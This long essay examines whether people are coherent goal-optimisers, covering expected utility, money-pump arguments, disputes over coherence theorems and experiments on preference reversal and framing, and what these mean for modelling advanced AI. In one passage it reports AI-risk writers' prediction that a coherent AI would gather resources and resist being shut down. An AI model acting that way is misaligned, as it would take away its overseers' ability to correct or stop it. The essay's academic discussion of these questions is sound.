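# Are People Coherent Goal-Optimisers? The Evidence, and What It Means for Modelling General AI

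## What it means to optimise a goal, and the claim that people do not

Economics, decision theory and much AI research share a standard picture of a rational agent as a goal-optimiser. Such an agent ranks the outcomes its options could bring about, and chooses an action because it best advances one goal or one ranking of outcomes. Economists use this picture to predict what people buy, and AI researchers use it to reason about what a very capable machine might do. Critics reply that people, who were until recently the only highly intelligent agents available to study, do not work this way at all.

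### The model

The model starts with a set of options, the things an agent could do now. The agent has preferences, each of which ranks one option over another; an observer may infer a preference from a choice, or the agent may hold it as an attitude without ever acting on it. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Utility theorems state which conditions on a ranking guarantee that such a function exists. When the agent cannot be sure what an option will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

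EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an option, o is an outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The total for each option is its expected utility, and the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose Ana, a writer, sits down at nine to write until noon, but twenty minutes later she picks up her phone and reads her messages. Ten more minutes of writing would have a utility of 10. Reading dull messages would have a utility of 2, but her editor may have changed the brief, and finding that out now would have a utility of 60. If Ana thinks there is a one in ten chance that the brief has changed, reading has an expected utility of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8, so she should keep writing. Then the phone buzzes, and she raises her estimate to one in five. The expected utility of reading rises to 13.6,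 so she should look. New information changed which action was best, even though her utility function stayed the same.

### Four descriptions of one morning

That is the most flattering account of Ana's morning. There are also weaker accounts, which rule out less of what she might do.

If Ana has one fixed goal, she would still be writing unless she had learned something new since nine, from the buzz or elsewhere. She would also have little reason to ask a friend to hide the phone, since her later self would want exactly what she wants now. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* disputes this description, denying that humans or any other animals are agents that maximise expected utility.

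Perhaps Ana's goals change, with one in force at each instant. At nine the goal is a finished draft, and at twenty past it is to know what her friends are doing. She pursues the second as single-mindedly as the first, opening the conversation most likely to hold news. *Cohering and decohering* (2023), a blog essay, describes something similar. A person writing while dinner cooks notices a fire in the kitchen and turns wholly to the fire. In between comes a brief "decoherence" as the mind switches, which the essay describes as essential because it permits quick switches between very different states. The essay rests on introspection, but if the account is right, "one goal at each instant" is slightly too strong, because there are moments between goals when none is in force.

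Ana might instead follow a set of rules, such as "look when the phone buzzes", or keep within a set of acceptable behaviours, without comparing outcomes. A set of acceptable behaviours is looser than a rule because it doesn't select among its members. Writing, reading messages and making tea are all decent things for a writer to do before noon. A rule-follower behaves differently from a goal-optimiser when the rule is no longer useful. After a month in which every buzz has brought an advertisement, a rule-follower still looks at the phone, while a goal-optimiser has stopped.

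In the weakest description, Ana has neither a goal nor a rule, only an urge to do something now. When she is writing a hard sentence and can see her phone, she reaches for it. If the phone is in the next room, she writes until noon, although the messages matter just as much. If a friend asks why she looked, she will say she was expecting to hear from her editor, and she may believe it.

The distinction between rules and impulses is less clear than it seems, because an observer can always describe Ana's impulse as a rule, such as "when the sentence is hard and the phone is in view, pick up the phone". For the distinction to mean anything, Ana must be able to state the rule, notice when she breaks it, and use it to correct her behaviour.

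The fixed-goal description has the same problem, but worse. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reports an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who built on an earlier observation by others. The objection concerns a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can give it a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise, where a "situation" is the whole history of the world so far. The creature then maximises expected utility perfectly. By the same construction, Ana does too, whatever she does with her phone.

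So the statement that people do not maximise utility is false by construction unless we limit what counts as an outcome. If utilities attach only to things like finished drafts and answered messages, Ana's behaviour can fail to fit any utility function. Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* applies the point to machines, arguing that engineers might build a system that can be modelled as a utility maximiser but is not goal-directed. Similarly, whether Ana is a goal-optimiser under the definition depends on whether she acts as she does because the action serves the goal. A utility function fitted to her behaviour afterwards does not show whether she does.

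### The claim that people just do things

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, makes the claim against the model sharply. The participants treat GPT-3 and PaLM, language models from OpenAI and Google, as the state of the art, which places the exchange in about 2022. The opening post, *Understanding differences between humans and intelligence-in-general to build safe AGI*, warns against ascribing human attributes to AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. It asks readers to list the most important differences. Its own suggestions include that AI systems, unlike humans, can be copied at will and restored from a backup.

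One commenter thought the list missed the crux, which is that "humans are not coherent agents with goals, we just do things". People act at random, or by routine, or by "sphexing", and not so as to advance the goals they state. (The word comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*, which in a much-repeated story inspects its burrow again and again if an experimenter keeps moving the prey it has left at the entrance.)

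The reply welcomed the point but denied that it marks a difference between people and machines. It argued that a designer cannot build coherence into an AI that also has to learn well. Each agent has to work on its coherence continuously, because new knowledge can contradict the assumptions behind its goals. The commenter conceded that an AGI's goals might shift, but said that at any one instant one assumes it has a goal to optimise, a set of rules, a set of acceptable behaviours, or some mixture of these. The commenter claimed that people do not have even that: "There is no inner coherence ever", and they do what they are compelled to do in the moment.

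Neither participant offered data. The commenter cited a "personal feeling", and the reply referred in general terms to its writer's own research. The view that coherence takes continual work is easier to test, however, than the view that people never have any inner coherence. Suppose Ana plans on Monday to write until noon on Tuesday, and does. Someone who holds that people are never coherent can answer that she happened to feel compelled to write on Tuesday. But if compulsion explains keeping a plan as well as dropping one, no behaviour could count against the claim, which is also the problem with the twitching creature's utility function. If coherence takes continual work, people who work at their plans should keep more of them than people who do not, and the gain should fade when the work stops.

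A LessWrong contributor made a related argument that modelling people as goal-directed agents with some biases is useful only for very coarse predictions. On this view, goals and decisions are abstractions that fail once the details matter. People spend nearly all their time repeating the same routines, and any goal that explained those routines would be a strange one, so forecasts of what people will do should instead be based on their tendencies. The contributor was glad that people are not strong optimisers, because the ones we know, such as natural selection and public corporations, look monstrous by ordinary moral standards. Another contributor objected that the hope had been to use the power of optimisation to serve humane values, but this objection concerns what people should become and does not affect the argument about how to predict them.

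Repetition in people's lives is weaker evidence against goal-optimisation than it first seems, because a person who succeeds at staying fed, solvent and on good terms with the family will live much the same day many times over. Disruption is a better test. If the road to Ana's office is closed, a forecaster who knows that she wants to get to work will look for her on the other road, while one who knows only her habits has little basis for a prediction. If her phone is put back on her desk during a hard paragraph, the forecaster who knows her habits does better. I expect tendencies to predict better on ordinary days and goals to be useful on unusual ones, but how often each predicts better has to be measured.

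Other contributors to the forum defend human coherence outright. One says that coherence mostly means avoiding any action that would leave a person with less of everything they want than some other available action would. The person may want many things, including enough leisure to avoid burning out. By that standard, this contributor argues, highly capable people act coherently most of the time, especially when they pursue something well defined, such as making money.

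### Four senses of coherence

The word "coherent" has several meanings, so someone who denies that people are coherent and someone who says that most capable people are may both be right. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives a general notion that helps to sort these meanings. A set of things is coherent when many local constraints, satisfied together, yield a useful large-scale property. The essay's example is a table of stored Fibonacci numbers. If the first two entries are 1 and every later entry is the sum of the two before it, then the last entry is correct, however long the table. For agents, there can be different kinds of local constraint and different kinds of large-scale property.

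| Sense | Definition | What its absence looks like in Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Choice consistency | Coherence at one time: the agent's choices fit a single ranking of the options | At one sitting she picks writing over messages, messages over tea, and tea over writing |
| Consistency over time | The agent later carries out what it earlier preferred or planned, unless it has learned something new | With no buzz and no news, she drops at twenty past nine the plan she made at nine |
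| Unity of purpose | The degree to which an agent's separate activities serve one overall aim | Her novel, her choir and her feud with a neighbour have nothing in common |
| Sustained organisation | The ability to keep many steps working towards one task, whatever else the agent does | She loses track of which chapters she has revised, and the book stalls |

An agent can have any of these properties and lack others. At nine, Ana may rank writing above messages and messages above tea, then twenty minutes later rank messages above tea and tea above writing. Each ranking is orderly, so she has choice consistency at both times, but she has abandoned her plan. A person can also keep to a plan without choice consistency. If a man resolves on Sunday to take tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea all week, and does so, no single ranking fits his choices.

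Unity of purpose, choice consistency and sustained organisation are different properties, and a person can have one without the others. Suppose a woman divides her free time among a novel, a choir and a garden. She would give up an hour of choir for two in the garden but never for less, and she trades off the novel just as consistently. One utility function can describe all her choices, even though she has no overall aim. A zealot may do everything for a single cause but lack sustained organisation, so that he misses the train to the rally and leaves the leaflets at home. A wedding planner can have that organisation without a single purpose, keeping two hundred steps on course for a couple she does not much like and then spending her evening on whatever turns up.

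The LessWrong commenter's claim that people do not act to advance their stated goals is about consistency over time and perhaps unity of purpose. It is not about sustained organisation, which people clearly have, at least sometimes and in groups, as when they build bridges or compile dictionaries.

An agent whose preferences conflict also differs from one that has none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that arguments for coherence apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. A creature that merely acted on impulse and wanted nothing would not be incoherent, because the standard would not apply to it. If Ana puts the phone down at ten and is annoyed with herself, her annoyance suggests that she did prefer something and failed to get it, and that an account of her in terms of momentary impulse alone would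 omit this preference.

### Behaviour, inner workings and other minds

These disputes mix together three questions. The first is how people behave, which an observer can study by recording their choices, comparing them with one another and with earlier plans, and counting the inconsistencies.

What goes on inside people is harder to establish, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Someone who weighs outcomes carefully may still choose inconsistently by mistake, while someone who never weighs anything may behave consistently because his habits suit the stable setting in which they formed. In *All of Shmi's Comments + Replies*, on the Alignment Forum, Shmi argued that a person's values are independent of one another at best and often contradictory, and that their apparent coherence is an "illusion" and a rationalisation. Jacy Reese Anthis asked in reply what exactly would make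 it illusory, arguing that whatever the brain puts together meets the standard many theorists set if it lets people go about their business without catastrophe. Anthis's example was filling a container with water, which people manage without catastrophe but Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia*, did not. Both could be right, because Shmi was talking about what lies behind the behaviour and Anthis was judging by how the behaviour turns out.

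The two participants in the LessWrong exchange largely agreed about people but disagreed about what human incoherence implies for AI. The commenter thought incoherence sets people apart from an AGI. The other participant thought that the neural-network agents of the time were less coherent than people, and expected AI to remain incoherent until long after it had become superintelligent. That participant also suspected that researchers assume a coherent AI partly because an incoherent one is harder to model. Because the two held much the same view of people, evidence about people alone could not have settled their disagreement. They also needed a reason to think that machines resemble people, or differ from them, in whatever makes an agent coherent.

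## Why theorists expect coherence: money pumps and utility theorems

One reason theorists expect capable agents, whether people or machines, to end up with consistent preferences is that an agent with inconsistent ones can lose things it wants and get nothing in return. Philosophers and economists developed this argument to say how a rational person should choose. AI researchers later used it to predict how a very capable machine will choose, and that prediction needs different support from a claim about how people should choose.

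### A money pump, step by step

Suppose Ana can have her coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two (B) or three (C). She can't taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each preference is sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses this example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

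Ana has cup A and 100 coins, and she will pay 1 coin to swap any cup for one she prefers. A trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | Ana gives | Ana gets | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 coin | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and 1 coin | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and 1 coin | A | 97 |

Ana now has the cup she started with and three fewer coins. After 33 rounds she has cup A and only one coin left, even though she wanted to make every swap. If a coin is too much, the argument still works with a smaller payment, as long as she would pay something for each swap.

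Ana can escape this pump by looking ahead. Suppose she knows all the offers in advance and knows that refusing one ends the trading. Once she had B, she would pay for A, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A and 97 coins, while refusing it would leave her with C and 99. She prefers C, so she will refuse the second offer. Because she knows this, she accepts the first offer and ends up with C, having paid once for something she wanted.

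Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The trader first asks for 1 coin to let Ana keep cup A and leave. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B for free, and if she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C for free. Ana reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C. That makes the second offer a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A with 99 coins and B with 100. She prefers A by more than a coin, so she pays. Her foresight leads her to pay even though she could have kept A and all 100 coins by refusing all three offers.

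### The axioms and the theorem

Preferences can be disorderly without running in a circle. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for a fully orderly ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Modern textbooks usually give four:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
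- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Ana's taste in coffee violates this.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, provided the chance of X is high enough. It also prefers Y to some such gamble in which the chance of Z is high enough.
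- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability *p*, and otherwise Z, to a gamble that gives Y with probability *p*, and otherwise Z. This holds whatever Z is.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that, for any prospects X and Y,

X is at least as good as Y for the agent exactly when Σ p(o | X) × u(o) ≥ Σ p(o | Y) × u(o).

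We can derive Ana's utilities from her preferences over gambles. We assign a utility of 1 to her best outcome, a finished draft, and 0 to her worst, a wasted morning. If she satisfies the axioms, she is indifferent between an answered message and a gamble that gives her the draft with some probability and the wasted morning otherwise. If that probability is 0.3, an answered message has a utility of 0.3. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a prospect with its matching gamble, which reduces the prospect to an overall chance of the finished draft. Ana prefers whichever prospect has the higher chance.

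The theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits Ana's preferences, not that she has one in her head or consults it. Her preferences may come from habit, rules or careful calculation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, separates the claim that a system calculates expected utilities from the weaker claim that it behaves as if it did, and adopts the weaker one because it is enough to predict behaviour. The theorem also does not involve trading or loss, so anyone who argues from money pumps that agents will maximise expected utility must explain how the pumps relate to the theorem.

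### From exploitation to expected utility

The AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky made influential arguments that supply it. In a slightly reworded version of Bales's reconstruction, the reasoning goes:

1. Anyone who violates one of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss.
2. A highly capable agent will not be open to such trades.
3. So a highly capable agent will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, will act as if it maximises expected utility.
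4. Knowing that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Writers who worry about advanced AI often go on to predict that such an agent will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down. But none of the four steps depends on the agent being a machine, so if they are sound, a highly capable person should also be a goal-optimiser, at least in outward behaviour.

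### Whether every violation leads to a loss

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as proof of step 1. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examines the theorems they cite and finds that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage both concern which preferences a utility function can represent, and Savage's also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve certain losses, because someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But these arguments apply only to beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. However, its proof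 assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive.

Theorists have to build a separate money pump for each axiom, and nobody has built one for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but would never give up Y for a gamble between X and Z, however small the risk of Z. As Bales explains, this agent would pay a penny to remove a risk of Z, whether that risk was 10%, 1% or 0.01%. This may be odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because without paying the agent might have ended up with Z.

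Completeness is the axiom that matters most for people. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two piles of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one option would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

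A money pump can exploit such gaps, but only if she makes trades that her preferences don't require. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album in exchange for both, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg for the album, and if she accepts again, she has the egg without the dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, having given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent is safe from every money pump for completeness, yet it does not maximise expected utility.

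Gustafsson had already argued that an agent should choose only by comparing the options still open to it. By the time of the second offer, the egg and dollar are out of reach, so they are a sunk cost and give no reason to refuse the egg. Gustafsson says the mistake was the first swap, and argues that rationality requires complete preferences. This is a serious position on rationality but a weaker prediction of behaviour, because an agent with a memory can follow Thornley's policy whether or not it is rational. A homeowner who turned down £300,000 for her house in June may well refuse £290,000 in July because she turned down the higher offer. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed for modelling an AI's behaviour, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

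Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and it cannot be money-pumped, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that having no cycles is a weaker condition than transitivity, which the utility theorem requires. Shah had already acknowledged that his theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every move. In the end they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

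People often have gaps in their preferences like the one between the egg and the album. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) calls incomplete preferences "ubiquitous in ordinary life" and aims to revise decision theory to accommodate them. Many philosophers do not regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. Most decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, ask only that a person could fill in her missing preferences without breaking the other rules. The owner of the egg passes that test, since she could decide to rank the album above both the egg and the egg with a dollar. Ana's preferences over coffee fail it because they are circular, and adding more preferences would not change that.

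Gaps in preferences can also make people look more inconsistent than they are. Suppose a researcher makes the owner of the egg choose, and she picks the egg over the album, then the album over the egg plus a dollar. If the researcher records both choices as preferences, they contradict her obvious preference for the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this criticism of the data developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply the data usually have no way to say that two options are incomparable.

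Conversely, in one unusual setting, an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between two prospects when one is better whatever happens. Savage's framework allows infinitely many possible states of the world, each with probability zero, although together they have probability one. Suppose one prospect is better than another by 1 unit of utility in the first state, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The first thousand states together have probability zero, and the gain in every later state is less than 1/1,000, so the difference in expected utility is less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any number of states, so the difference must be zero and the agent is indifferent. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) proves that every agent in Savage's full framework has some indifference of this kind if there are countably many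 states, and extends the proof to larger sets of states with a further mathematical assumption. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The practical importance is doubtful, since most probability theory rules out such probabilities, and the indifference does not by itself give a trader a way to take the agent's money.

### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

Even if every violation could lead to a loss, capable agents might accept the risk. Competition gives companies strong reasons to make good decisions, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Bales imagines a board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking while the board's majority preferences form a cycle, like Ana's preferences about coffee. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because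 the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

A money pump needs a trader who knows the victim's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Ana may never meet such a trader outside an experiment designed for the purpose. Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't protect her from the ways people usually take advantage of one another, such as lies, threats and better information. Gustafsson doesn't claim otherwise. The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* is about what rationality requires, and it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet a pump.

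Protecting an AI against money pumps also has drawbacks. Bales points out that developers who work on making an AI's preferences satisfy the axioms could have used that effort to teach it about the stock market, where ignorance might lose it more money. Maximising expected utility exactly, over finely described states of the world, takes an impractical amount of computation, so a real agent could at best approximate it. An AI with circular preferences might also have a reason to keep the circle in a successor it builds. If the original prefers C to A, and the successor's non-circular ranking puts A above C, the successor will spend resources on getting A when the original would rather have C.

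Greater intelligence may not bring an agent closer to the axioms, either. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who observed that many nonhuman animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while people violate them in various ways. One explanation is that an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Ana's circular preferences depend on her noticing both taste and health, and an animal that cared only about sweetness would take the third lump.

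Bales still thinks that developers' work on a capable AI will probably push it towards expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a real danger. The same should be true of people. If a professional trader's pricing implied circular preferences, her employer would soon object, but her preferences among coffees could stay circular all her life.

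### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

Shah objects that the conclusion would be empty even if every earlier step succeeded, because any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the examples of a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, since neither seems to want anything that it could lose. Shah adds that such an agent could be intelligent, since it might predict the future superbly without its predictions affecting what it did. He agrees that nobody would build one, but this does not follow from the mathematics of utility.

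Ana's trades can be defended in the same way. Bales describes someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. That person might value ending with an apple more than ending with a carrot. Ana might likewise have wanted that exact sequence of coffees and been willing to pay three coins for it. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay replying to Shah, gives the everyday example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and who has not fallen for a money pump.

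To preserve the money-pump argument, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference. This blocks the excuse, but it relies on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and that judgement does not come from the axioms.

Grace makes two replies to Shah. First, his argument concerns what is logically possible, while a forecaster wants to know what is likely. Some utility function fits the twitching robot, but that doesn't make twitching as likely as any other behaviour. Second, an agent's coherence depends on what it wants, so being able to describe its behaviour as coherent doesn't show that it is. Grace imagines two couples, each in a parked car. One couple are enjoying a chat. The other are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we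 expect the second couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

In her AI example, an assistant offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes classes they can't attend. The whole sequence is consistent with some utility function, but if the assistant cares about saving money and getting a good membership, it has a reason to change. Grace sees three ways such a reason could have an effect. The agent may reform itself, its makers may correct it or select a better version, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

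She expects the changes to make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Someone willing to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of colours. They then waste less and get more of what they wanted.

But this happens without outside help only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, risks losing enough to bother about it, wants to fix it and can change its own preferences. AI Impacts lists these conditions and acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Ana can notice that she regrets reading her messages, but she can't simply decide to find them less tempting.

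In the discussion under the AI Impacts essay, Grace and Shah largely agreed. Coherence arguments may explain how an agent that already has some weak goals comes to pursue them consistently, but they don't show that an intelligent agent will have goals at all. Shah had set out to argue against that second inference.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was less satisfied, because Grace's reply relies on inner preferences that nobody yet knows how to define without going back to behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of a computer game. Health points have something to do with health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a points system for deciding which patients to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that points could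 help doctors rank patients, but not that they would help anyone understand livers. By the same reasoning, a utility function might summarise Ana's choices usefully and still be a poor guide to why she picks up her phone.

### What the theorems establish about people and other agents

The utility theorem is a conditional statement, so it can't show that people are coherent, and their inconsistencies don't refute it. Money pumps show that someone with circular preferences would lose money under certain conditions. They give Ana a reason to change circular preferences that keep losing her money, but little reason to decide between the egg and the album before she has to. Grace remarks that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made people coherent.

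A person could satisfy every axiom and still lack unity of purpose, like the woman with the novel, the choir and the garden. So the theorem doesn't imply that a coherent agent is devoted to one thing.

The axioms also describe preferences at one time, and Gustafsson's pumps hold the agent's preferences fixed until the trading ends. But Ana's preferences change during the morning. Suppose that at nine she pays a friend a pound to take her phone away, and at twenty past she pays another pound to get it back. She ends up with the same phone and two pounds less, although she may have had an orderly ranking at each moment. To predict that loss, an observer would need to know how her preferences change, which none of the four axioms describes.

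An agent that cares about definite things, such as money or finished work, and can notice and correct its own waste has a reason to get rid of circular preferences. That reason is stronger when others can profit from them. But we would need separate evidence about what the agent wants, and how it came to want it, to conclude that it has a single fixed goal.

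## Preferences formed at the moment of choice

The utility theorem and the money pumps both start from preferences that an agent already has. Psychologists have asked whether people have such preferences. If Ana had a complete ranking stored in her head, an experimenter could ask about it in any reasonable way and get the same answer, apart from occasional mistakes. But in many experiments, the answer depends on how the experimenter asks. One explanation is that people form the preference while answering or choosing, rather than recalling it from a stored ranking. Psychologists call preferences formed this way constructed preferences.

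### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

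In their first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. No money was at stake. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

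The students weren't simply indifferent between the bets, since those who chose the safer one rated the strength of their preference at about 3.1 out of 4, whether or not their prices later contradicted it. The pattern also persisted with real money. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel, after long individual instruction and with reminders of their earlier answers. Six always reversed when they had chosen the safer bet, and five sometimes did.

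Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) gives the figures for one pair of bets, each worth nine chips on average. Among the gamblers who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. But about 88% of all the gamblers did so, so for this pair a gambler's choice barely predicted which bet they priced higher.

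The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen reasons why it might not matter to economics in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). For instance, people might have had too little at stake, been bargaining when they named a selling price, or behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. They saw how much this threatened their own field, because the pattern suggested to them that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even simple choices.

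Economists later raised the payoffs or laid the cash on the desk in front of the subject, and still found many preference reversals. Slovic recounts that researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### Which axiom the reversals break

Suppose Ana chooses the safer bet, then says she would sell it for $3.80 and the riskier bet for $6. If her price for a bet is the sum she values exactly as much as the bet, then

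$3.80 ~ safer bet ≻ riskier bet ~ $6

where ~ means that she is indifferent and ≻ means that she prefers what is on the left. By transitivity, she prefers $3.80 to $6. Since she also prefers more money to less, her preferences form a cycle.

A trader could exploit this reversal. He sells Ana the riskier bet for $6, swaps it for the safer one, which she likes better, and buys that back for $3.80. She ends up with no bet and $2.20 less. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students whose preferences had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about a money pump of this kind. The other two refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

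The derivation assumes, however, that Ana would be indifferent between a bet and the price she names for it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this assumption in 1990 by also offering a sum of cash between the two prices. Suppose they offer Ana $5. If she prefers the riskier bet to the $5, and the $5 to the safer bet, her choices are circular. But if she prefers the $5 to the riskier bet, her choices are consistent, and her $6 price for the riskier bet was too high to match them.

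According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals in that study were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, the principle that a person's preference should not depend on how it is elicited. Overpricing of the riskier bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals.

The four axioms of the utility theorem describe a ranking. Procedure invariance is a separate assumption that an observer needs in order to infer that ranking from choices or prices. Grether and Plott's remark about optimisation is therefore stronger than the later evidence supports. Most people who reversed could have been choosing by an orderly ranking, though not the one their prices implied.

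### The same outcomes in different words

Wording can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the first. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

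Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shift to the reference point from which people measure outcomes. People tend to avoid risk when they see the options as gains and to take risks when they see them as losses. Saving 200 people sounds like a gain, while letting 400 die sounds like a loss. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people and found the same shift, but about half as large.

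Different people answered the two versions, so the result doesn't show that any one student held both preferences. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems does show an inconsistency within individuals. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% made the opposite choices, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That is $10 better whether the gamble succeeds or fails. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and put the two combined bets to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better one.

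### How a task can produce a preference

In Slovic's theory, people construct an answer from whichever features of the options the task draws their attention to. Ana goes through different steps when she prices the two bets than when she chooses between them.

| Step | Naming a price | Choosing |
|---|---|---|
| What the task makes salient | The dollar amounts, because the answer must be in dollars | The differences between the bets, above all in the chance of winning |
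| How Ana weighs the features | She starts from the $16 prize and adjusts it downwards, but not by enough | She gives most weight to the chance of winning, which supplies a good reason for choosing |
| What answer results | A high price for the riskier bet | The safer bet |

Slovic and colleagues call the effect in the middle column compatibility, because a feature gains weight when it is in the same units as the answer. If they are right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. When they replaced cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

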